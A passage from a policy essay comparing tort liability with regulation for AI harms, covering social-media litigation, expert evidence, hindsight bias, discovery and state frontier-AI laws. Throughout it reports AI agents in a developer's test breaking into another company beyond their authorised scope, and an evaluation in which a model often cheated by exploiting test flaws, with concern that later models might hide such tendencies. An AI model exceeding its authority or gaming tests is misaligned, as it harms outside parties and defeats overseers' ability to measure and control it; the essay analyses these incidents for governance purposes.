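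The K.G.M. verdict was meant to be the first of several test cases among more than 3,300 suits in California's state courts. If every claimant won $6 million, the total would be about $20 billion. But no second individual trial had reached a verdict by early November, because the companies settled or the claimants dropped their remaining claims. Law professor Eric Goldman points out that a settled test case does not show what the other claims are worth (Bansal, 2026, *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*). Gregory Dickinson, another law professor, thinks the companies have decent arguments on causation but do not trust juries to accept them. If so, the size of the settlements partly reflects the companies' unpopularity and is an unreliable measure of the harm they did.

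Public nuisance law allows suits over harm to a whole community without tracing each person's injury. New Mexico used it against Meta. In August 2026 Judge Bryan Biedscheid compared Meta's platforms to factories and the psychological harm to children to their pollution, according to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). He ordered Meta to pay $567 million, most of it to treat the harm, on top of the $375 million a jury had imposed in March. He also ordered warnings, restrictions on AI chatbots and a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18. Meta said it would appeal.

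The order did not restrict infinite scroll, autoplay or the recommendation algorithm. KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026) reports that Biedscheid repeatedly cited Section 230 and the First Amendment as reasons he could not restrict them. He also thought that restricting features that its competitors could keep would harm Meta. A court deciding a case against one company cannot easily solve that problem.

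Nuisance claims are far from certain to succeed. In November a California appeals court refused to revive nuisance and negligence claims by four school districts against Meta, Google, Snapchat and TikTok (Curley, 2026, *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*). But a small school district in Kentucky was due to receive $27 million in settlements before its case reached trial (The Standard, 2026, *What's the latest in US trials*).

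California has also passed a law that would bar competing platforms alike, from January 2027, from giving users under 16 autoplay or feeds personalised with their data. Google, Meta and TikTok sued in November to block it, citing the First Amendment and Section 230, according to IBTimes UK's *Google, Meta and TikTok Sue To Block California Law*. Regulation can apply the same rule to every company, but courts may still block it over the objections that limited the New Mexico order.

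### Which AI harms courts could deal with

The table shows how four kinds of AI harm would fare under these rules.

| | Can the victim identify the developer? | Is the causal link close enough? | Would a court award damages for the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's own agents break into another company | Yes, if records survive | Yes | Uncertain without physical damage |
| A criminal commits fraud with an unidentified model | Rarely | Only if the misuse was foreseeable | Uncertain, because the loss is purely financial |
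| AI-generated disinformation misleads voters | Sometimes | Doubtful | No, except to someone it defames |
| One developer's release pushes a rival to cut safety work | Yes | No | Yes, but only from the rival |

People defrauded with the help of an AI model may have no practical way to recover their money from its developer. If a fraud takes $800 from each of 100,000 people, the losses total $80 million, but no single loss would justify a lawsuit. A class action would not help if nobody knew which model the criminals had used. A regulator could require every developer to detect and block fraud without having to trace each loss to a particular model. This requirement would work less well for open-weight models, because the developer cannot see how criminals use them.

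Election disinformation is harder still for tort law to address because most of its victims have no injury that a court would recognise. A citizen whose neighbours voted differently because of a false story, for example, has no claim. A politician might have a claim for defamation. Tran describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal, though the claim did not go ahead.

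Weil calls such harms "legally noncompensable". A developer would owe nothing for them, however rich or well insured it was, which distinguishes them from catastrophes that are too expensive for it to pay for. Like Weil, van der Merwe and colleagues think these harms need policies other than liability, and they suggest requiring developers to take precautions against their models being used to interfere in elections. In the United States, such rules could face First Amendment challenges like those against California's social media law.

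Weil's category also includes harm with no proximate cause, such as harm from competitive pressure. In his example, Meta releases an open model, Llama 4, and Chinese developers learn enough from it to catch up with the leading companies. This pressures OpenAI to move faster and take less care, and OpenAI then releases a system that injures people. The victims could sue OpenAI, but Weil thinks no court would plausibly hold Meta liable.

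Making OpenAI pay for all the harm it causes might not remove the problem. Suppose releasing a model early would win a developer $500 million of profit from its rivals, while adding one percentage point to the chance of a $20 billion accident. The developer would expect to pay an extra $200 million in damages, so it would release early even if it could pay in full. Most of the $500 million would only move from one company to another, but the extra risk would be a real loss to society.

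How much these gaps matter depends on how much AI harm falls into them. Weil contrasts AI with climate change, where nobody can trace a particular flood to one company's emissions and a tax works better than lawsuits. He expects AI harms to be more concentrated and easier to trace. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that even a perfectly calibrated liability system would give developers far too little incentive to be careful. Weil is probably right about a large accident, because governments and victims would try hard to find the cause. His argument is weaker for everyday fraud and disinformation, which few people have a reason to investigate.

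To address competitive pressure, Weil suggests regulating open releases directly, coordinating internationally, and granting antitrust exemptions so that developers can agree to slow down. Meta's August 2026 settlement with nearly all the states includes a limited attempt to make rivals accept similar restrictions. The deal is worth up to $17.1 billion by the New York attorney general's count and requires a default two-hour daily limit for users under 18. Of the payment, $5 billion depends on YouTube, TikTok and Snap reaching similar agreements, which gives the states a reason to press all three. Neither YouTube nor TikTok had joined by early November.

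## How courts and agencies find out about technical risk

Economists treat tort law as a kind of regulation by judges, as Posner explains in *Regulation (Agencies) Versus Litigation (Courts)* (2009). A judge learns about one accident, after it has happened, mostly from people paid by the two sides. Shavell points out that this inquiry can be much more thorough than a routine inspection. An agency can employ its own specialists, compare companies and test a product before it hurts anyone, but much of what it knows comes from the industry.

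### Experts and juries

In an American lawsuit, each side chooses and pays its own expert witnesses. Judges can appoint a neutral expert but seldom do. Lawyers cross-examine the other side's experts, and jurors, who usually have no technical training, decide whom to believe. Weil considers this workable for AI because juries already decide many technical cases this way. It works best when both sides can hire good experts, but many of the people who know frontier models best work for the developers or used to, so a claimant may struggle to find an expert who is free to testify.

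Before an expert can testify in federal court, the judge has to find the testimony reliable. The Supreme Court set out the test in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether the morning-sickness drug Bendectin caused birth defects. The judge considers whether the expert's theory is testable, whether other specialists have reviewed it, how often the method gives wrong answers and whether the field accepts it. Many states use the same or a similar test.

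Some evidence about AI systems would pass this test more easily than other evidence. For example, METR and Redwood described what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, and another researcher could check that description against the surviving records. Their explanation of why the agents did it is harder to check, because researchers disagree about how reliably a model's written reasoning reflects what drives its behaviour. A judge might admit the description and exclude the explanation.

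Courts have disagreed about whether to admit animal studies in drug cases. *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner 1997) cites one court that excluded them because there was plenty of data on people, and another that admitted them. The nearest AI equivalent is a test of an agent in a simulated company, and judges could also disagree about whether to admit that.

### Hindsight

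Even jurors who understand the technology judge a past decision knowing how it turned out. This can lead to hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it was. *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) tested the effect of this bias on judgments of negligence with 76 Stanford undergraduates.

Each student listened to a recording of about 30 minutes, with slides, about a city that had built a drawbridge. Employing a bridge operator each winter would cost $100,000. Without one, ice or a loose boat could get stuck under the bridge and cause a flood costing $1 million. The operator was worth hiring if the chance of a preventable flood was above 10 percent a year, and the students were told to apply that threshold.

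One group of 25 students attended a planning hearing before any flood, and only 6 of them (24 percent) said that the city should hire the operator. The other students acted as jurors after a flood had damaged a bakery, and they heard almost the same evidence. Of the 26 who received ordinary instructions, 15 (58 percent) found the city liable. The judge warned the remaining 25 about hindsight and asked them to imagine how events could have turned out differently, but 14 of them (56 percent) still found the city liable.

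The students decided alone, whereas real jurors deliberate. The judge also did not tell them that the claimant has the burden of proof, which may have exaggerated the effect. A trial, unlike a planning hearing, may also encourage people to look for someone to blame. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* distinguishes hindsight bias from outcome bias, the assumption that people who cause accidents must have been careless.

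The experiment does not show whether the jurors or the students at the planning hearing misjudged the risk. Kamin and Rachlinski accept that people may underestimate dangers that have not yet materialised. The students at the hearing were in effect playing regulators, and if the true risk was above 10 percent, three-quarters of them made the wrong decision.

An accident is also evidence about risk. Suppose the annual chance of a flood is equally likely to be 2 percent or 12 percent. The average is 7 percent, so the city is right not to hire the operator. After a flood in the first year, the higher figure is six times as likely as the lower one, and the best estimate rises to about 10.6 percent. A rational juror would now want an operator but should still clear the city, because negligence depends on what the city should have known before the flood.

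The first serious accident with a new kind of AI system could greatly change estimates of its risk. Weil prefers a jury's estimate to a regulator's because the jury makes its estimate after the accident, with that extra information. The information is useful for deciding what precautions the industry should take next, but in a negligence trial it can also mislead jurors, who are supposed to disregard whatever the developer could not have known.

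Kamin and Rachlinski expect hindsight bias to make potential defendants spend too much on safety. That could partly offset the weak safety incentive of a developer that cannot pay for a catastrophe. But the offset would be unreliable, because the bias matters most after moderate accidents, when courts still function and the developer can still pay.

### What agencies know

An agency that sets a rule before anything has gone wrong avoids hindsight bias. Its staff can also follow a technology for years, while a jury disbands after one trial. The agency can also collect information from the whole industry. Suppose five developers each have a one in five chance per year that an agent escapes from a test. Each developer would wait five years on average for its first escape, but an agency that received reports from all five would see about one escape a year.

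An agency with the right powers can also produce its own evidence. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets standards, as the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports.

Nothing comparable exists for AI in the United States. The closest body is a small division of the Commerce Department, which the government recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to the Associated Press, it receives $10 million a year, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. Two former officials said the government had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear officials could now soften the centre's findings to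 suit the industry, while others hope the connection will bring it more prominence and money.

CAISI also depends on the companies' consent. An executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, but developers can refuse. The testing framework is confidential, and neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A review shortly before release would not have covered the internal model that led the Hugging Face attack.

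The UK AI Security Institute has a budget of roughly $80 million a year, about eight times CAISSI's, but it too relies on voluntary access. The European Commission's AI Office has much stronger legal powers. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or through outside experts, and fine providers that refuse. But the act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before they reach the market. If OpenAI were European, it could have argued that the office had no authority over its July test.

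Agencies also borrow expertise from the industry. CAISSI's new test, DualChem, has 600 questions on chemistry that could be used for good or harm. It came out of a partnership with Scale AI, a data company in which Meta bought a 49 percent stake in 2025. Scale tried the test on about 30 frontier models, which scored about 50 percent on average and about 67 percent at best. Models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question could have a harmful use, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The questions are not public, which makes the test more useful to officials because developers cannot easily train their models to do well on it. But officials who could not have written the test may also find it hard to judge what it misses.

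A legal power to order tests can achieve little if officials need evidence of danger before they can use it. Until Congress loosened the conditions in 2016, American chemicals law let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) require tests only after it found that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that many people might be exposed to it. By 1983 the agency had required testing for only 4 percent of new chemicals. The government's own testing programme was also slow. By 1987 it had tested 308 of the 594 substances that agencies had nominated as possible causes of cancer, and each study took about six to eight years.

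*U.S. Agency Experts in Shackles* (McGarity and Wagner, 2023) finds that politicians and courts constrain agency experts in many ways that outsiders cannot see. Limits on what officials know can delay action on products already in use. The Center for Progressive Reform's *The Omniscient Agency Myth* cites a medical journal article reporting that the Food and Drug Administration often takes several years to change a drug's label after the evidence appears.

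### Deciding what reasonable care required

Courts often explain reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Under this formula, a defendant is negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. Suppose full monitoring of a hacking test costs $1 million and cuts the chance of a $50 million break-in from 6 percent to 1 percent. Monitoring prevents $2.5 million of expected harm, so a developer that leaves it out is negligent.

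In practice the claimant has to name a precaution that the developer failed to take. A frontier developer could, for example, have isolated its tests better, stopped a test after a warning, checked a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it or protected the model's weights from theft. Jurors would hear what each precaution would have cost, what competitors do, what the law requires and what the developer's own safety policy promised. Van der Merwe and colleagues found little if any case law on general-purpose frontier models in 2024, so the first juries will have few precedents.

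Two hypothetical cases show how much the difficulty of identifying the precaution a developer should have taken can vary. In one, a company releases a model without carefully checking whether criminals could misuse it, and somebody uses it to write a destructive computer worm. The missing precaution is obvious, because the company should have checked more carefully. In the other, a user asks a model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended. The claimant would have to show which test or training method would have prevented this, and experts may not agree that any would.

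*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts use an AI system's safety architecture as evidence of how careful the people behind it were. Jurors would have something concrete to examine, but they would still have to decide how much safety was enough. They would also have to look at which safeguards were running at the time. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's production guardrails were not running.

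Weil argues that strict liability is easier for courts to apply because they do not have to decide what reasonable care required in a highly technical setting. He is largely right about a case like Hugging Face's, where the cause of the attack is clear and most of a negligence trial would be about breach. Strict liability would simplify a misuse case much less. If terrorists made a chemical weapon with a model's help, the victims would still have to prove that the help mattered, and experts would argue over whether the terrorists could have made it with textbooks and a search engine. The court would still have to value the harm.

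A court can skip the question of reasonable care if a statute lists the activities subject to strict liability. If a judge has to decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, experts would still have to argue about how well precautions work.

### Discovery, step by step

Discovery gives a private claimant more power than CAISI has to obtain a developer's internal records. But the claimant must first file a complaint that survives a motion to dismiss, which means the judge must find that the alleged facts, if true, amount to a plausible legal claim. This is difficult for people harmed by a danger that only the company knows about, because they have to allege the facts before they can see the documents. Hugging Face could quote OpenAI's technical report in its complaint, but the victim of a fraud committed with an unidentified model might not know enough to survive the motion.

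A company has to preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. OpenAI had reason to expect one by 20 July, when it connected its agents to the attack. Emails and chat messages would not be enough in such a case, because an expert who wanted to repeat the test would need the same version of the model, its instructions and the software it was using. Preserving evidence can conflict with privacy. In May 2025 the judge handling evidence in the *New York Times*' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted.

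Each side then requests documents from the other. Hugging Face would want messages from the team that saw the early signs in May, records of the July outage and any memo approving the restart. OpenAI's lawyers would search the company's files and could withhold confidential legal advice. A judge can also reject requests that would cost too much for what is at stake.

Lawyers next take depositions, in which witnesses answer questions under oath before trial. A claimant could ask the OpenAI leaders who handled the July incident what they had heard about the agents' message board, and ask the people who saw the board in May whom they told.

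Much of what a lawsuit uncovers may stay secret. A judge can issue a protective order that stops the claimant from sharing trade secrets or details that would help someone repeat an attack. If the parties settle, the agreement can require the claimant to stay silent and return the documents. Regulators and other developers might then never learn what went wrong.

### The tobacco documents

The tobacco litigation made company documents public because the states made disclosure part of the settlement. The companies agreed to publish online the millions of pages they had produced in lawsuits brought by Minnesota and others, and the University of California, San Francisco, keeps them in a searchable archive. The documents show company scientists and executives discussing nicotine addiction and the link between smoking and cancer during years when the companies publicly disputed both.

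Wagner (2006), in *When All Else Fails*, argues that litigation is sometimes the only way to make products safer when manufacturers conceal the information needed to judge those products. The Center for Progressive Reform adds that facts uncovered in lawsuits can lead to new safety regulation.

The tobacco archive supports Wagner's argument, but it does not show how discovery compares with investigation by a well-equipped regulator. Congress did not give the Food and Drug Administration clear power over cigarettes until 2009. An agency with inspectors and the power to demand documents might have found the same papers decades earlier. But private lawyers working for a share of the damages had a strong reason to read millions of pages, and few agencies could have afforded to do so.

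Lawsuits have begun to reveal decisions about AI safety too. Filings in New Mexico's case against Meta, made public in January 2026, included internal messages in which safety staff objected to AI companions that could hold romantic or sexual conversations with minors. Meta accused the state of picking documents selectively. California's suit against OpenAI could uncover more about the Hugging Face attack than METR and Redwood did. OpenAI let them examine only seven days, while discovery can also cover the decisions made before then, in May and early July.

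### The incentive not to investigate

Discovery can only uncover what a company has studied or recorded. In 1997 no toxicity research was available for more than 80 percent of the chemicals on the market, and Wagner holds the courts partly responsible. Victims of a disease that appears long after exposure need scientific research to prove what caused it. The manufacturer is best placed to do that research, but if it does none, victims can rarely sue. If it finds a danger, its research may become evidence against it, and even an exemplary testing programme does not reliably protect it from liability.

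Suppose a product has a 20 percent chance of containing a hidden defect that would do $200 million of harm. A $1 million study would reveal it. The maker could then spend $10 million on a fix that would prevent $150 million of the harm, but $50 million would still come from units already sold. The study would reduce the expected total cost to society from $40 million to $13 million. But suppose victims could prove causation only one time in 20 without the study, and always with it. The maker would expect to pay $2 million if it skipped the study and $13 million if it did the study.

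Companies can also influence what other people find out. *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner, 2024) describes how companies, especially in biomedicine, have postponed or reduced liability by controlling the research that legal claims depend on. Wagner (2004) found that companies with a lot at stake also pay to discredit public research suggesting that their activities are harmful.

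Reporting rules can also discourage research. A chemical company that reported worrying results could expect restrictions on its product or demands for more tests, while a company that had not looked for problems usually drew no attention. Similarly, if a law requires AI developers to report only the escapes they notice, a developer that monitors its tests closely will have more to report than one that does not.

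Frontier developers have some reasons to investigate that chemical companies lacked. They need to know what their models can do in order to sell them, and an attack on another company is likely to come to light anyway. Wagner also recognises that causation is much easier to prove when harm appears immediately. Developers therefore probably have the strongest incentive to stay ignorant of slow effects, such as how years of conversation with a chatbot affect a user's mental health.

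Fear of discovery can also affect what employees write down. If an engineer wrote that an agent had a 10 percent chance of escaping, a claimant could use that number as the probability in Hand's formula. A cautious lawyer might tell engineers to discuss such estimates only by phone. The company would then have less to hand over in a lawsuit, but the people running the next test might never see the warning.

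### Ways to encourage investigation

A legislature can require every developer to run certain safety tests, monitor its systems and report incidents. This is the most direct remedy, because a developer could no longer lawfully avoid investigating its systems' risks. Officials would need the power to order tests without first proving danger. Otherwise they would need evidence of risk to order the tests that could provide it, as the EPA often did with chemicals before 2016. The main weakness is that a developer could run the required tests and investigate no further.

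Courts could create a duty to test if legislatures did not. In *Deciphering the Chemical Soup*, Lin (2010) proposes treating a failure to test chemicals as a public nuisance even if nobody can show a physical injury. If courts did the same for AI, judges would have to decide which tests were adequate, usually with less technical help than an agency would have.

Another option is to protect a company's good-faith risk assessments from being used against it in court. Similarly, American law generally bars claimants from using a safety improvement made after an accident to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise delay the improvement. Protecting risk assessments would encourage employees to write frankly, but it could also hide proof that managers knew of a danger and ignored it. Tobacco companies routed some research through lawyers so they could claim it was confidential legal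 advice. Any protection for AI developers should therefore cover opinions and estimates but not test results or incident logs, and it should apply only if the company gives the assessment to a regulator.

Strict liability reduces the penalty for knowledge because a company owes the same compensation whether or not it knew of the danger, so research that prevents accidents saves it money. But strict liability would not lead the maker in the example to do the study, because the $2 million it expected to pay was already based on owing damages whenever victims could prove causation. Wagner criticises a 1992 article by Shavell on this point, saying it wrongly assumed that victims had other sources of information. Courts could instead presume causation when a company had skipped basic tests. If the maker could not rebut that presumption for a defective product, it would expect to pay $40 million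 without the study, which would then be well worth its cost.

The punitive damages Weil proposes would give developers a new reason not to record what they know. The awards would depend on the catastrophic risk that a developer should have foreseen, so a developer that had written down an estimate of 2 percent would struggle to persuade a jury that the right figure was 0.2 percent. His scheme would work better alongside a legal duty to estimate the risk, so that a developer could not help its case by avoiding an estimate.

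## Ways of specifying how safe an AI system must be

A duty to investigate risks does not specify how safe a developer's systems must be. The table compares five of the ways the law can do so for one danger, an agent that acts outside its authorised scope, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

| | What the developer must do | What officials must know beforehand |
|---|---|---|
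| Prescriptive rule | Isolate test machines with specified software and record every command | Which precautions work |
| Performance standard | Keep unauthorised actions below 1 in 100,000 tasks | What rate is acceptable and how to measure it |
| Management-based duty | Write and follow a plan for keeping agents within their authority | What a sound plan contains |
| Approval | Hold back an agent until an official accepts its test results | Which tests predict behaviour and how much risk to accept |
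| Liability | Pay for the harm an agent does | Nothing, though a court must later trace the harm and value it |

### Naming the precaution

A prescriptive rule is the easiest to check, because an inspector can see whether a company has installed the required software without understanding the model it is meant to contain. The developer knows exactly what to do but has little choice of method. But officials have to pick a precaution that works for every company and revise the rule as the technology changes. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) point out in *Management-Based Regulation* that such rules can demand too much in some places and too little in others. Requiring one method also removes a firm's reason to look for a better one.

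A developer can take every precaution the law requires and still have an agent get past them. If the law had listed the isolation software to install, OpenAI might have complied fully and still had the same escape. Officials could instead require that no agent reach the internet from a test. But that would be a performance standard, because it specifies a result, and someone would have to measure whether developers meet it.

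### Measuring the result

A performance standard lets the developer choose how to meet it, for example by training the model differently, restricting the agent's tools or having a person approve each risky step. Coglianese and Lazer expect that this freedom makes performance standards cheaper than prescriptive rules for the same benefit, provided the government can measure the result.

Measuring rare failures takes many tests. To be 95 percent confident that an agent exceeds its authority in fewer than 1 in 100,000 tasks, a tester needs roughly 300,000 tasks without a failure. At $10 a task, that would cost $3 million, which a frontier developer could afford. It is harder to make the tasks resemble real use and to be sure that the agent behaves as it would outside a test.

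METR (2026) ran into a related problem in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. A law could use this measure to decide which models need strict containment, although it measures ability rather than safety. During the tests, Sol often cheated by exploiting flaws in the test environment or using methods that the task did not allow. METR detected more cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

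METR's standard method, which counts cheating as failure, gave Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours, and excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400. If a law required strict containment for models with time horizons above 24 hours, Sol would be exempt under the standard method and covered under the other two.

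METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its test suite take a person eight hours or longer (METR, 2026), and discarding attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other test scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend. That is a sensible expert judgment, but a company facing a fine could easily contest it in court.

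A standard could instead limit cheating, since a model that cheats on a test is already doing something it was not authorised to do. But METR believes cheating rates can depend on the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions, so the parties would argue over those. The tester can also count only the cheating it detects, so a developer would pass whether its model had stopped cheating or had learned to hide it. METR says it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because they might have learned to hide them.

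The tester's independence matters too. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's report. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A statute could fix this fairly simply by giving testers a right to publish. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR has since proposed that assessors look beyond the model by analysing a developer's internal incidents and asking whether its agents could do serious harm undetected.

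### Requiring a plan

A management-based duty requires a company to study its own risks, write down how it will control them and, usually, follow what it wrote. Coglianese and Lazer argue that this approach suits cases where officials cannot easily measure results and where firms differ too much, or change too quickly, for one prescribed method. Frontier AI fits this description well. The few frontier developers work in broadly similar ways, but their methods can change within months, and METR's experience suggests that results are hard to measure.

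One example is food safety. American meat inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture issued rules requiring meat and poultry plants to find the points where contamination could be controlled, set a limit at each one, monitor it and correct any breach. A plant does not need advance approval for its plan, but inspectors can read the plan and the records and take their own samples. An AI developer could similarly list the points where an agent might gain access it should not have. Its plan could also name who must be told about a breach before a test restarts, which might have helped OpenAI between late May and July.

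The main danger of requiring companies to plan is that a company writes a weak plan or ignores a good one. Coglianese and Lazer work out what the state has to enforce using a simple model, in which a firm compares the cost of planning with the gain it expects from acting on the plan. Suppose a study of how AI agents escape costs $1 million and has a one in five chance of finding a fix worth $3 million to the developer. The expected gain is only $600,000, so the developer skips the study. If the law requires the study and it finds the fix, the developer will adopt the fix without being ordered to.

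Massachusetts relies on this logic for toxic chemicals. Its law requires large users to plan how to use less but does not require them to carry out the plans. In one survey, about 80 percent of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. That is encouraging, although the results were self-reported and one small project was enough to count.

Planning alone does not help if the developer's study finds a fix that would cost it $5 million and save other companies $50 million. In that case, the state also has to enforce the plan. But if it enforces only the plans that firms choose to write, they may stop planning or hide the expensive options they find. Coglianese and Lazer think the state probably has to enforce both planning and implementation in most cases.

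Even then, the results may be modest. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash conclude that such strategies can help but are unlikely to be reliable enough to serve as the main way of protecting the environment. American states are nevertheless relying mainly on this approach for frontier AI.

### The state frontier laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover the security of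 model weights, the use of outside assessors and the risk that a model used internally will get around the company's oversight.

The act does not set a common level for what counts as a dangerous capability, so each developer decides for itself. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, OpenAI applies its own framework and treats the models as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but not in AI self-improvement.

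Most cases of an agent exceeding its authority would fall outside the act's definition of catastrophic risk, which requires a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Developers must publish a report on each new frontier model they deploy, but not on one they use only internally. But large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify.

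The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation also applies when a large developer breaks its own framework, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. This turns a company's promises into legal duties, but also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep them vague. Prosecutors could easily prove that a company broke a promise to investigate every alarm within 24 hours, but would find it harder to prove that it broke a promise to investigate "as appropriate". For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2 percent of that revenue. The attorney general enforces the penalty (Morrison Foerster, 2025), so victims would still need to bring an ordinary claim for damages.

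New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar model. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she announced that large developers would have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. The attorney general could seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

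Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. A California State Assembly committee had wanted yearly third-party audits from 2030, but the final California act requires only that developers describe how they use outside assessors. An auditor can find out whether a company follows its plan. Without an auditor, California officials would learn this mostly from the company. But if the law does not specify how safe the plan must make the system, a company with a poor plan can still pass an audit.

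Fixed thresholds can also become outdated. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a threshold set at today's frontier will eventually cover small companies with ordinary models. He adds that many earlier thresholds missed reasoning models, which get much of their ability from training after the initial run. SB 53 partly addresses both problems by including a revenue test and counting the computing used in later training. But if better methods let a developer match today's models with a quarter of the computing, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold. Ball would instead regulate frontier companies, including all their models and internal practices. This approach suits the risk from agents better, because the danger depends partly on the tools and access a company gives them.

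### Permission before release

Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024) describes approval regulation as mandatory testing combined with an official's power to refuse approval. The developer chooses how to build its system but must produce evidence that satisfies the regulator. The threat of delay can be much stronger than the threat of a fine. If a model would earn $10 million a day, a month's delay costs $300 million, 300 times California's maximum penalty for one violation. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) similarly argues that drug companies have strong reasons to comply because they cannot sell without approval, whereas large technology firms often budget for fines.

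Carpenter and Ezell doubt that frontier AI is ready for drug-style approval. A drug regulator examines a fixed molecule and mostly knows which harms to look for. There is no established test for catastrophic danger from AI, and a customer may change a model's risk after approval by retraining it or giving it new tools. An agent approved for answering email, for example, might behave very differently with access to a company's servers. Requiring new approval for every such change could overwhelm the regulator, but the original approval would mean little if no change required it.

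Requiring approval before release would also miss internal tests like OpenAI's. Carpenter and Ezell consider requiring permission earlier, for large training runs or for the data centres that house the models. Regulators might be able to enforce such a rule, because training a frontier model takes enough computing power that data-centre operators could notice it. But a regulator would have to decide before training how dangerous the finished model might be, and would need many more staff than AI agencies have now. For comparison, Carpenter and Ezell note that American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners.

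The federal government has avoided formal licensing. The Next Web reports that a draft of the June 2026 executive order would have required a 90-day review before release, but the final order made the review voluntary. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a licensing system has emerged anyway. When Anthropic decided to widen access to its Fable and Mythos models, the White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States. Anthropic could not separate these users from the rest, so it shut the models down. Fable returned weeks later with tighter safeguards. Cato complains that no outsider knew what had made the model too dangerous or what would make it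 safe enough. The episode shows that officials can stop a model quickly, but a developer cannot design its systems to meet an unpublished standard. Formal approval would at least give the developer criteria to work towards and a decision to appeal.

### Naming only the price

Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the developer, which Weil considers an advantage. He argues that prescriptive rules are good at making companies adopt established safety practices but bad at making them look for new ones. He thinks negligence has the same weakness, because reasonable care requires only established practices, whereas strict liability rewards any discovery that prevents harm.

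Weil is right about prescriptive rules, but his argument is weaker against the other forms of regulation. A developer can invent a new way to meet a performance standard, but has no reason to go beyond it. An approval requirement can give developers a reason to do research when existing tests would not convince the regulator. A planning duty can make a company search for new precautions, but it cannot easily make the company search hard. Strict liability gives a developer more reason to search hard, provided the developer expects to be sued and could pay.

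Even a solvent developer may do too little safety research, because its rivals can copy what it finds. Suppose a $30 million project would produce a containment method that saves each of five developers $10 million in expected damages. Together they would save $50 million, but a developer that paid for the project alone would lose $20 million unless it could charge the others. Weil accepts that safety research has this problem and suggests prizes, subsidies and direct government funding. Once someone finds a method that works, a prescriptive rule can require every developer to use it, including those that liability doesn't influence because they couldn't pay the damages or they underestimate the risk.

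## Industry influence, slow rules and the advantage of large firms

A safety rule cannot bind any developer until a legislature or agency writes it. Critics of regulation say that the industry shapes the rules in its own favor, that the rules come too late, and that large firms can afford to comply while small ones cannot. All three criticisms also apply to liability, though not equally.

### Capture, and how to prove it

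Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the interests of the industry it regulates. The economist George Stigler gave the theory its classic form in 1971, arguing that industries acquire regulation and have it run mainly for their benefit. One of his examples was occupational licensing, which can keep newcomers out of a trade. A firm may have millions of dollars at stake in a rule that costs each citizen a few cents, so the industry has far more reason to organise than citizens do.

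Companies influence regulation by lobbying and donating to campaigns. Officials may go easy on firms they hope to work for, and former officials lobby people they know. An agency may also depend on the industry for information, as the federal AI testing centre, CAISI, did when it worked with Scale AI on a chemistry test. Officials can also come to share an industry's outlook without being offered anything.

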